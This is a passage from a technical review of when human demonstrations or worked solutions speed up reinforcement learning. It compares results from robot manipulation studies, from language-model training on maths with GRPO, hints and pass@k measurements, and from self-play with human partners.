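The gain from demonstrations depends on which reward the agent without them receives. Agents given only the sparse reward failed on three tasks where agents with demonstrations succeeded. Demonstrations also made learning 3.5 to 29 times faster than the shaped reward did. Shaping is also a form of human help, and Rajeswaran and colleagues call the work careful and laborious. An engineer with a fast simulator may therefore be choosing between an afternoon of recording demonstrations and several days of adjusting a reward.

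Whether reward shaping works also depends on the algorithm. A second algorithm, DDPG, failed to learn successful policies with the same shaped rewards, despite considerable tuning. The demonstrations were not enough by themselves either, since policies cloned from them could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail.

### Six tasks at Everyday Robots

Lu, Hausman and colleagues (2021), in *AW-Opt*, compared algorithms on five grasping tasks and one navigation task. One algorithm, QT-Opt, had previously learned to grasp from large amounts of practice. It received the same recordings as the others, but it learns by contrasting successes with failures, so it learned nothing from recordings of successes alone. In a test on real robots, QT-Opt trained only on recorded successes never picked up an object in 612 attempts, while the researchers' own method, AW-Opt, succeeded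 53% of the time. When the recordings included failures, QT-Opt succeeded 61% of the time and AW-Opt 58%.

On tasks with only successful demonstrations, QT-Opt is therefore a rough substitute for a reward-only agent. The two methods compared as follows:

| Task | Recordings | Result after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to a given point | Prior data | Both reached 90%, AW-Opt about three times sooner |
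| Pick up a green bowl (simulated) | 120 demonstrations | AW-Opt learned with less practice |
| Pick up anything from the middle of three bins | 1,000 demonstrations | AW-Opt reached a much higher success rate |
| Pick up compostable rubbish from the middle bin | 300 demonstrations | On the real robot, AW-Opt succeeded 49% of the time and QT-Opt never |

In a shorter account of the study, also titled *AW-Opt*, Yan and Lu (2021) report that QT-Opt made no progress during practice on tasks with seven-dimensional actions. The driving task has only two action dimensions, but it also had a dense reward, and its agent received 240 distance readings and a goal position instead of a large camera image, so we can't tell from the study which of these differences made it easy. AW-Opt had a larger advantage in sorting rubbish than in picking up the bowl, and the same model of arm did both tasks, so the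 number of joints can't explain that difference. Part of the reason may be that a robot earns a reward by chance less often when it must pick out one kind of object from a cluttered bin than when it may take anything.

Agents practised the two rubbish tasks in a simulator that altered its images to look real. Across the study, agents made between 20,000 and 200,000 practice attempts. At 20 seconds each, 200,000 attempts would take a single physical arm 46 days.

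### Why walking is different

Engineers often train legged robots in a simulator with a shaped reward and no demonstrations, then transfer the policy to the physical robot. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* cites such work among the successes of reinforcement learning in simulation.

Walking suits learning from environment reward alone because better movements earn more reward almost immediately. Random movements shift the robot slightly forwards or backwards, so some earn more than others when the reward is for forward speed. A stride also repeats, so an improvement earns more reward with every step. In grasping, a gripper that misses the block by a centimetre earns no more than one that misses by a metre, unless an engineer has added a reward for getting closer.

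*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) measured what recordings add on simulated walking and running tasks. Its method, RLPD, takes half of each training batch from recordings and half from the agent's own practice. With a dense reward and many recordings of mediocre walking, RLPD learned faster than an agent without recordings but ended at about the same level. Loading all the recordings into the agent's memory at the start also helped at first but limited later improvement.

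Recordings from other trained agents consistently helped when the learning agents had only camera images and a tenth of the usual practice. Recordings can therefore be useful for locomotion when practice is limited, but this result does not show how much human data would help.

Manipulation does not always need demonstrations, since the hand trained by Rajeswaran and colleagues learned all four tasks from a shaped reward alone. The division between walking and grasping therefore reflects how easily an engineer can write a reward that measures progress, and how much simulated practice is available. Three of the four tasks each took 50 to 98 hours of movement, which is little for a simulator but a lot for a fragile physical hand.

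Humanoid robots look like an exception in the other direction, because developers often train them to follow recordings of people moving even though simulated bodies can learn to run from a reward alone, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. These recordings usually contain limb positions but no motor commands, so they don't specify which action the robot should take. Developers use them as a detailed shaped reward that rises as the robot's pose gets closer to the person's.

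Researchers often use human recordings to make a robot move naturally, which a reward for speed does not measure. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that agents controlling a robot hand held the hammer strangely and moved erratically when trained on the shaped reward, while agents trained with demonstrations moved more like people. When natural movement is the goal, human recordings can be valuable even if they don't increase the native reward.

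### From hours to minutes on physical robots

RLPD also made small sets of human demonstrations more useful. On sparse-reward versions of the pen, door and ball tasks, it outperformed the best earlier method even when Ball and colleagues cut the recordings to 22 expert human demonstrations. This depended on *layer normalisation*, a small change to the critic that stops its estimates from becoming extremely high for unfamiliar actions. Without layer normalisation, the agent made no progress on any of the three tasks.

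HIL-SERL moved this approach to physical robots and added live corrections from an operator. It typically started with 20 to 30 demonstrations per skill. Most skills took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, and fitting a timing belt with two arms took 6 hours. All twelve skills reached 100% success, compared with an average of about 50% for imitation, which in most cases used the same amount of human data. The reinforcement learning agents also finished faster, in 5.4 seconds on average compared with 9.6 for imitation, because discounting favours faster policies.

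Since then, many researchers have started from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train these models on demonstrations of many tasks, often from several kinds of robot. Reinforcement learning then improves the model on one task. The table compares HIL-SERL with two systems from 2026, one from *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues) and one from *Achieve What You Imagined*.

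| System | Human data for the task | Imitation | After reinforcement learning | Reward-only result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, 12 skills | 20–30 demonstrations, usually with corrections | 50% | 100% | 0% on the three skills tested |
| EXPO-FT, 8 tasks | Demonstrations where the pretrained model needs them, and corrections | 68% | 100% | Not tested |
| *Achieve What You Imagined*, 4 tasks | 40–200 demonstrations | 43% | 75% | Not tested |

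EXPO-FT needed 14 to 35 minutes of practice data per task for skills such as flipping a toy egg with a spatula and potting a pool ball. These times include only when the robot was moving, while HIL-SERL's training times also include pauses and computation, so the two are not directly comparable.

In the recent studies, as in many earlier ones, every agent has some human data, so the results mainly show what practice adds to demonstrations. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, starts each of five real tasks with 20 demonstrations and compares its method with three other ways of using human guidance.

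Dong and colleagues tested HIL-SERL, which starts without a pretrained model but still uses demonstrations and corrections. With the standard amount of practice, it never picked up a cube in 30 trials and potted the pool ball once. With more practice, it picked up the cube 27 times and potted the ball 13 times. The pretrained model therefore reduced the practice needed on both tasks, but most of its advantage on the cube disappeared when HIL-SERL had more practice. Picking up a cube is a simple movement, but the cube's starting position varied widely, and Dong and colleagues attribute much of HIL-SERL's difficulty to such variation.

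Their procedure starts by measuring how often the pretrained model succeeds on the new task. If the rate is too low, they collect demonstrations and train the model on them until it succeeds about 40% of the time, then begin reinforcement learning. An engineer can use this success rate to tell when the model has enough successes to learn from, but not how long practice would take without demonstrations.

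*π\*0.6* (2025) tested longer tasks with a large model from the company Physical Intelligence. After pretraining and demonstrations of each task, the robots practised folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. Practice more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved failures.

For T-shirts and shorts, the robots practised without any corrections. Each round had 300 attempts, and success passed 90% after the first round. If every attempt lasted the maximum 200 seconds, a round would take about 17 robot hours. Each round of box assembly had 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections, which would take 160 robot hours if every attempt lasted the maximum 600 seconds.

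The robots explored little beyond the variation already in their policy. *π\*0.6* describes this as reasonable when the imitation policy already acts sensibly. Starting from random movements, the same method would have had little chance of discovering how to make espresso. The experiments included no reward-only condition to measure this, but one would probably have scored zero.

### Which properties predict the need?

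Longer tasks are harder, but even short ones can need demonstrations. In experiments by Nair and colleagues, reward-only training failed at a task with a single grasp and one second of movement. In HIL-SERL, robots trained with 200 demonstrations and no corrections flipped an object in a pan 100% of the time, inserted a memory card 48% of the time and never assembled a car dashboard. The finished policies took 3.8, 4.8 and 8.8 seconds on these tasks, respectively. The longer tasks needed more human help, although the dashboard also required two arms. Reward-only training failed on all three, so task length did not predict whether robots needed some human data within the training budget.

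The chance of success under random movement explains the arm and hand results better than action dimension does. The block-stacking arm had only four numbers to choose and never learned to grasp from reward alone, but the hand had 24 joints and eventually learned to turn the pen from a sparse reward. The pen starts in the hand, where random finger movements sometimes turn it to the right angle, while the arm, moving randomly, has to find the block, surround it and lift it. An engineer can estimate the chance of random success in a simulator before training.

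Demonstrations save more time when a person has to reset the scene after each attempt. To learn to carry the ball, the hand needed about 176,000 attempts with the shaped reward and 10,400 with demonstrations. Each attempt lasted two seconds, so the demonstrations saved 92 hours. If a person also had to spend ten seconds replacing the ball after every attempt, the demonstrations would save 552 hours. They reduce the number of attempts by a factor of 17 in both cases, but the larger time saving makes the case for recording 25 demonstrations much stronger. Dong and colleagues list manual resets as a limitation of EXPO-FT, and people also had to reset the scene for *π\*0.6*.

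Simulator quality matters because it determines whether practice in simulation helps on the physical robot. Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the ball's mass and size after training, much as a real ball might differ from a simulated one. Policies trained on the shaped reward performed poorly, and those trained with demonstrations did much better. Engineers often prepare for an inaccurate simulator by varying its physics during training. When the researchers varied the ball in this way, the shaped reward no longer produced a successful policy in a comparable time, but training with demonstrations still worked. This evidence comes from one simulated task, but it suggests that demonstrations can remain useful even when simulated practice is plentiful, if the simulator has to cover a wide range of possible physics.

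## When do worked solutions help a language model that can be graded automatically?

Unlike a robot, a language model practising on maths problems can't break anything and doesn't need anyone to reset the scene after each attempt. If a program can check the answers, practice needs only computing time. Training on reward alone works very well on many such tasks. But on the hardest problems, a model may fail hundreds of times in a row, and a worked solution can then help much as a demonstration helps a robot arm.

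### Where the reward and the solutions come from

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the problem plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. The native reward comes from an automatic checker. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained models this way. On maths problems, the model wrote its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and the checker compared it with a reference answer. On programming problems, the checker ran the model's code on a set of tests. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

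A checker that looks only at final answers can reward a lucky guess. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, so a model guessing at random would be right 12.5% to 25% of the time. Frequent reward on such questions is weak evidence that the model can solve them.

Before the reward training, DeepSeek trained its base model to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mostly in Chinese and English, including a lot of mathematics and code. This *pretraining* resembles large-scale behaviour cloning, with the writers of web pages and books as the demonstrators. For a language model, "reward-only" therefore means that the later training includes no worked solutions for the task. The model starts out more like a robot with a pretrained vision-language-action model than like an Atari agent pressing buttons at random.

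Worked solutions can come from people or from stronger models. People often leave out the steps in which they check or reconsider their work, as *DeepSeek-R1* points out, and a model may need to learn those steps. A stronger model writes them out and can produce thousands of solutions cheaply, so most studies use solutions written by models. These studies show when outside help is useful, but they don't measure how much human-written solutions help.

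### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Most of these studies use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO samples k answers to the same problem and gives each one an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one answer out of 16 is correct, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 3.9 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

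A model that solves a problem with probability p produces at least one correct answer in a group of k with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per answer | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 16 | Groups of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.16% | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 12% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 15% | 72% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 99.9% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, a model needs 1,000 answers on average to produce a correct one, whatever the group size. The number of times training returns to a problem also matters. DeepSeek trained one model with groups of 16 answers for 1.6 passes through its questions. A question with a 0.1% success rate would have had about a 2.5% chance of producing a learning signal during that training, unless practice on other questions had raised the rate first.

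Groups of attempts with no success are common. In *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), small models failed all eight attempts on nearly half of the problems in a batch of 256. A model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) solved fewer than half of the problems in a widely used training set when given 32 attempts at each in *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026). In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), reward-only training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked on an easy set of problems, but the reward collapsed to zero on a hard set.

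Novelty bonuses eventually replaced demonstrations in many hard Atari games, but the two exploration methods that Qu and colleagues tried on a language model did not make more of the hard problems solvable. One method rewarded the model for keeping its choice of the next token uncertain, and the other allowed larger updates towards rare correct answers. Both made the model's text increasingly random, and random variation in single tokens rarely adds up to a new idea for a proof or a calculation. Other kinds of exploration bonus might do better.

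### What DeepSeek's worked examples added

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from its base model without any worked solutions, rewarding it for correct answers and for separating its reasoning from its final answer. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives.

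R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers returned to the base model and first trained it on thousands of worked examples. Most of these began as R1-Zero's answers, from which the researchers kept the correct and readable ones. People rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, another model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, supervised training on a broader mixture of data, and a final round of reinforcement learning that also used reward models for helpfulness and safety.

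| Test | R1-Zero (reward only) | Worked examples only | Examples, then reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese maths olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
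| Preferred answers (AlpacaEval) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |

Training on a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, but those examples contained what R1-Zero had learned through long reinforcement learning. After its own reinforcement learning, the model trained on these examples still scored slightly below R1-Zero on AIME and well below it on the Chinese olympiad, though it did better on programming problems and much better at following instructions.

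These differences do not cleanly measure the examples' value, because other parts of DeepSeek-R1's training also affected its results. The model was also rewarded for staying in one language, and the DeepSeek researchers found that this reward slightly reduced its performance. Its largest improvement on AlpacaEval came in the last stage of training, which used the reward models. Still, with a reliable checker and an already strong base model, reward alone was enough to reach a very high level in mathematics. The examples mainly improved qualities that the checker did not measure.

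### Does reward teach anything new?

Worked solutions mostly save time if reward-only training can teach a model to solve problems that were previously out of reach. If that training only makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, the model needs outside help, such as worked solutions, to solve new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models' pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, before and after reward-only training. With a large k, pass@k shows roughly which problems a model can solve at all.

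A model can improve on one attempt while its range shrinks, as in this invented example with two problems:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. By contrast, training a smaller model on solutions from a stronger one raised pass@k at both small and large k.

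A model given hundreds of attempts might reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that the original model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning. Programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test, showed the same pattern.

Others dispute the conclusion. Qu and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, *ProRL* and *e3*, as evidence that careful training design can reduce this narrowing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on a planned sequence of problems can extend a model's abilities. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change their result.

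The *POPE* experiments give some support to each side. Qu and colleagues collected problems that their model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. Reward-only training on 256 of these raised pass@16 on the same problems from 7.4% to 32.9%. It also raised pass@16 on a new competition from 53.0% to 63.8%, so training had not narrowed the range of problems the model could solve in 16 attempts. But in the earlier study, many original models overtook trained ones only at more than 16 attempts. Some of the "unsolved" problems were also within the untrained model's reach, since it scored 7.4% on them.

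The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities matters less than it first appears for predicting the gain from worked solutions. If a model finds a correct answer once in 100,000 attempts, that answer is already within its range in principle, but a training run with groups of 16 attempts will almost never sample it. An outside solution can then help even if reinforcement learning adds no new abilities. If the model succeeds once in 20 attempts, reinforcement learning alone will find successes to reinforce either way.

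### Adding a solution to the group

The simplest way to use worked solutions is to train the model on them before reinforcement learning begins. LUFFY, the method in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, instead adds them during reinforcement learning. Each group of answers to a problem contains seven from the model itself and one correct answer from DeepSeek-R1.

LUFFY measures advantage as reward minus the group average, so the outside solution has less influence on problems the model has learned to solve. If the model's seven answers all fail, the average is 0.125, so the outside solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and the model moves strongly towards it. If six of the seven succeed, the average is 0.875 and every correct answer, including the outside one, gets an advantage of only 0.125.

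Without a further change, the model mostly copied the parts of the solution that it already gave a high probability. It improved quickly at first but ended at about the same level as reward-only training. LUFFY therefore changes the weight of each token in the outside solution. It multiplies the usual update by about 8 for a token the model gives a probability of 1%, and by about 0.3 for a token at 50%. This shifts training toward steps the model would not have taken by itself.

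The table compares methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. The mathematics score is an average over six problem sets, and the other score covers general science and academic questions.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Reward only | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Supervised only | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Imitation loss added to reinforcement learning | 40.1 | 46.0 |
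| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Yan and colleagues' method, LUFFY, adds tens of thousands of solutions from a much stronger model to reward training. It scored 4.6 points higher in mathematics than reward-only training, a modest gain beside the 26.5 points that reward alone had added. The gain was 10.4 points on olympiad problems and 3.2 on the easier MATH-500 set, but LUFFY scored 1.8 points lower on Minerva. On hard problems where reward-only training of the Llama model had collapsed, LUFFY's reward rose steadily.

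### Starting partway through a solution

A third approach gives the model the beginning of a solution and has it complete the rest. This resembles starting an Atari agent partway through a recorded game, except that the model reads the beginning as part of the question. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It solves the whole problem in 0.032% of attempts, so about one in 200 groups of 16 attempts contains a success. Given the first three steps, it succeeds 4% of the time, and nearly half the groups contain a success.

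BREAD chooses the hint's length automatically. The model first makes eight attempts without help. If all fail, BREAD adds the first half of a reference solution and samples again. It lengthens the hint if all the new attempts fail, shortens it if all succeed, and trains on the group once the results are mixed. As the model improves, it needs fewer and shorter hints.

Hints from a worked solution can help even when the learner can't copy the full solution. Zhang and colleagues, who developed BREAD, explain this with a walk along a line. An expert gets from 0 to 100 in 20 jumps of five positions, but the learner can move only one position at a time, so it can't copy any of the jumps. Moving at random, it typically needs about 10,000 (100²) moves to reach 100. If it can practise from each of the expert's stopping points, it needs about 25 (5²) moves to reach the next one, or 500 in all. A strong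 model's reasoning may similarly skip steps that a small model has to write out.

The next table shows accuracy on test problems for two small models. NuminaMath is the harder of the two sets.

| Problems and model size | Reward only | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | BREAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| MATH, 3 billion | 68.1% | 84.6% | 84.3% |
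| NuminaMath, 1.5 billion | 34.7% | 24.2% | 36.1% |
| NuminaMath, 3 billion | 47.5% | 53.7% | 64.7% |

On MATH, both ways of using solutions produced large, nearly equal gains. On NuminaMath, the larger model gained 17 points from hints, but the smaller one gained only 1.4. Gains are therefore not always larger on harder problems, because a model may be too weak to finish a solution even with help.

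Zhang and colleagues also selected 500 problems that their model had failed three times out of three, then trained on 400 and tested on the other 100. BREAD improved clearly, while reward-only training and supervised training, alone or combined, made little or no progress. But three failures are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, since a model that succeeds 20% of the time fails three times in a row about half the time.

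POPE uses a stricter test of difficulty, under which the model must fail a problem 128 times with answers of up to 32,000 tokens. For each problem, it looks for the shortest beginning of a reference solution from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. Half of the training examples then include this beginning as a hint. People wrote some of the reference solutions and Google's Gemini model wrote some, and the results do not separate the two. The table shows pass@1 on the hard training problems in the first column, and on new problems from AIME and the usually harder Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) in the other two.

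| Training | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.6% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems, reward only | 13.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems, with hints | 15.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard problems, supervised training on full solutions | 2.0% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems, reward only | 2.2% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems, with hints | 14.0% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

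In the last two rows, the gain from hints grows with difficulty, from 0.1 points on AIME to 3.5 on HMMT and 11.8 on the hard problems. When training used only the hard problems, hints added 1.9 points to pass@1 on them and 9.6 to pass@16. With 256 problems and 1,000 training steps, the model trained on each problem many times, so rare successes could accumulate without hints.

Adding easy problems removed most of that progress. With reinforcement learning, the model then improved mainly on problems it could already solve and learned the rest more slowly. Qu and colleagues call this effect *ray interference*. Most real training sets mix easy and hard problems, so hints may help more in practice than a test on hard problems alone suggests.

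Qu and colleagues argue that practice with hints helps a model even when the hints are gone because the model often restates and reconsiders the given steps, so it also learns to succeed from points it could have reached by itself. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating any part of the hint. It then did better with hints and worse without them, as their explanation predicts. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) likewise trains models on hard problems by giving them the beginnings of solutions they did not just generate.

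### When supervised training first backfires

Copying solutions before practice can leave a model worse off. On NuminaMath, it lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's final accuracy from 34.7% to 24.2%. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, training the same model on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 1,000 difficult questions lowered its accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 25.8% to 12.1%, before any reinforcement learning. The solutions were probably too complex for the small model to imitate, since larger models had benefited from them in earlier research.

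Supervised training can also make a model's answers too similar. Sixteen nearly identical attempts are only slightly more likely than a single attempt to include a rare success. Qu and colleagues observed this loss of variety even when they trained a model on a short hint followed by its own correct completion. After reinforcement learning, that model solved virtually no more hard problems than one trained with reinforcement learning alone.

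Supervised training on worked solutions may do harm that appears only on other tasks. In the LUFFY comparison, supervised training before reinforcement learning raised scores by 2.7 points in mathematics but lowered them by 12.5 in other subjects. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning performed better when a task's rules or images changed, while models given supervised training tended to memorise. It also found that some supervised training was still needed to stabilise the output format. A correct answer earns no reward if the checker can't find it, so a very low success rate may reflect a formatting problem that a few examples can fix.

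*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also reports that supervised training generalises less well than reinforcement learning, but notes that in relatively small models, supervised training on a stronger model's solutions can produce better reasoning. This is consistent with the problem of groups in which every attempt fails, since a small model has fewer successes to learn from.

A high score after supervised training does not guarantee a high score after reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models on different amounts and selections of solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. Repeating the same solutions kept raising a Mistral model's supervised score for up to four passes, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Supervised training substantially raised a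 Qwen model's score before reinforcement learning but lowered its final score. Training on the shortest solutions also raised scores quickly at first, but led to a worse final result than training on a random selection.

### Measuring a model before training it

Kang and colleagues looked for measurements that would predict the final score without running the reinforcement learning. One was pass@64. Another was how poorly the model predicted solutions that it had not trained on, which rises when the model starts to memorise. To estimate pass@k from n answers of which c are correct, they used

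pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With five correct answers out of 100, the estimate of pass@10 is 42%.

The table shows how well each measurement ranked the models by their final score, with 1 for a perfect ranking.

| What differed between the models | Model | pass@1 | Error on unseen solutions | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of solutions and repetitions | Llama, 8 billion | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
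| Number of solutions and repetitions | Mistral, 12 billion | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Selection of solutions | Llama, 8 billion | 0.69 | Not applicable | 0.94 |
| Selection of solutions | Mistral, 12 billion | 0.70 | Not applicable | 0.98 |

Pass@64 is a strong predictor here, plausibly because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to turn into frequent ones, and a model that succeeds at least once in 64 attempts already has them. The test covered only mathematics and GRPO, and it left out the Qwen models, whose final scores differed too little to rank.

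A forecaster can use these correlations to predict which of several versions of a model, each given different supervised training, will do best after reinforcement learning, but not whether that version will beat a model with no supervised training. Predicting scores rather than rankings also required reinforcement learning runs of up to five days each on some of the models.

To predict the gain from worked solutions, a forecaster needs to know how much a solution changes the model's chance of success. A pilot could sample 128 answers to each of 200 problems, then repeat the test with part of the solution included in each question as a hint. Problems the model already solves several times without a hint are unlikely to need help, and problems it solves only with a hint are the best candidates. If the model fails even with a long hint, the solution may assume knowledge it lacks. In that case,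 Zhang and colleagues suggest asking a stronger model for simpler steps.

Each half of this pilot takes 25,600 answers, so the whole pilot takes about 1% as many as the roughly 5.3 million DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced during training. If all 128 answers to a problem fail without hints, that shows only that the success rate is probably below 2.3%. A problem in that range might produce a success in almost a third of groups of 16 answers, or it might never produce one.

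The pilot can also make problems look harder than they are if it cuts off long answers. Qu and colleagues found that models often learn such problems easily by shortening their reasoning. A test on the untrained model also cannot reveal ray interference, which cut success on the hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2% in their experiments. They leave open whether anyone can predict that effect before training.

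### When checking is slow

Checking a maths answer takes a moment, but checking a change to a large program can require a long series of tests. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time needs about 1,000 attempts per success. Checking them all takes about 17 minutes at one second each, or almost a week at ten minutes each. Success rates also tend to be lower on long tasks, because mistakes add up over many actions.

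DeepSeek researchers did not use reinforcement learning extensively on software engineering in early 2025 because checking the model's work was slow, and DeepSeek-R1 improved little on the company's previous model on these tasks. Supervised data partly made up for this. When the researchers added software engineering examples and a large amount of general text, the model's score on Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing, rose from 25.6% to 44.8% before the final reinforcement learning. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in software projects, rose only from 44.6% to 45.6%.

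Worked solutions should help more on long tasks, because successes are rarer and each failed attempt uses more compute. But LUFFY, BREAD and POPE all trained models on mathematics, where a hint is a few lines of text. In a software project, a hint would also have to include the state of the files, tools and running programs partway through the work.

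## Does human data matter more when the agent must play with people?

When an agent shares a task with people, its score depends partly on what they do, whereas an automatic checker accepts the same answers from every model. People can't play the millions of games that training takes, so developers usually have the agent practise with copies of itself, which is called *self-play*. Self-play uses the results of games and no human data, so it counts as reward-only training. Whether it prepares an agent for people depends largely on whether those people are opponents or partners.

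### Opponents and partners

In a two-player *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each option equally likely. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, this strategy averages 0 against any opponent. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a number, called the *value* of the game, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that much on average. An agent that reaches an equilibrium through self-play therefore has this guarantee without knowing how people play. Human data might still help it score higher, for example against someone who always chooses rock.

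An opponent's mistake can't push the agent's average below the value of the game, but a partner's mistake can reduce both players' reward. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive one, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative one, it aims for a shared reward of 8 and gets 1 when the human errs.

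Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and both score 1 if they keep to the same side:

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent keeps right | 0 | 1 |

Keeping left and keeping right are both equilibria, and the native reward is the same for each. Self-play settles on either one with equal probability, and the agent then scores 1 with its copy. With people who all keep left, its expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. More self-play can't improve this, because the agent already gets the highest possible score in training. One demonstration of a person keeping left raises the expected score to 1.

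In this game, human data helps only when the agent's partners in the final test are people. Someone forecasting from exploration difficulty alone would predict no gain, because random choices succeed half the time.

One demonstration is enough because everyone follows the same rule. If only 90% of people kept left, an agent that copied one randomly chosen person would score 0.82 on average. A few more demonstrations would bring its average close to 0.9, the best possible score.

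Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, ran a larger version of this experiment. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for hitting each other. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent that moved to a group with the other convention scored poorly. The researchers then added an imitation term to self-play, using recorded actions from the group that the agent would join, which was made up of trained agents rather than people. Twenty actions, two from each driver, were enough to teach the agent the group's convention. Behaviour cloning on the same 20 actions failed because they showed too little about how to drive.

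### Go and StarCraft

The first versions of AlphaGo learned from thousands of human games before practising by self-play. AlphaGo Zero started from random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that, after three days and 4.9 million games, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

That result doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) list other changes in *AlphaGo Zero*, including using one network instead of two and no hand-designed inputs. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 Elo points; a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

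AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, because it used the new algorithm and network design together with human data and hand-designed inputs. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11. The researchers also trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves. It played better at first, but the self-play agent overtook it within 24 hours of training. In Go, human games helped early on but gave no visible lasting advantage.

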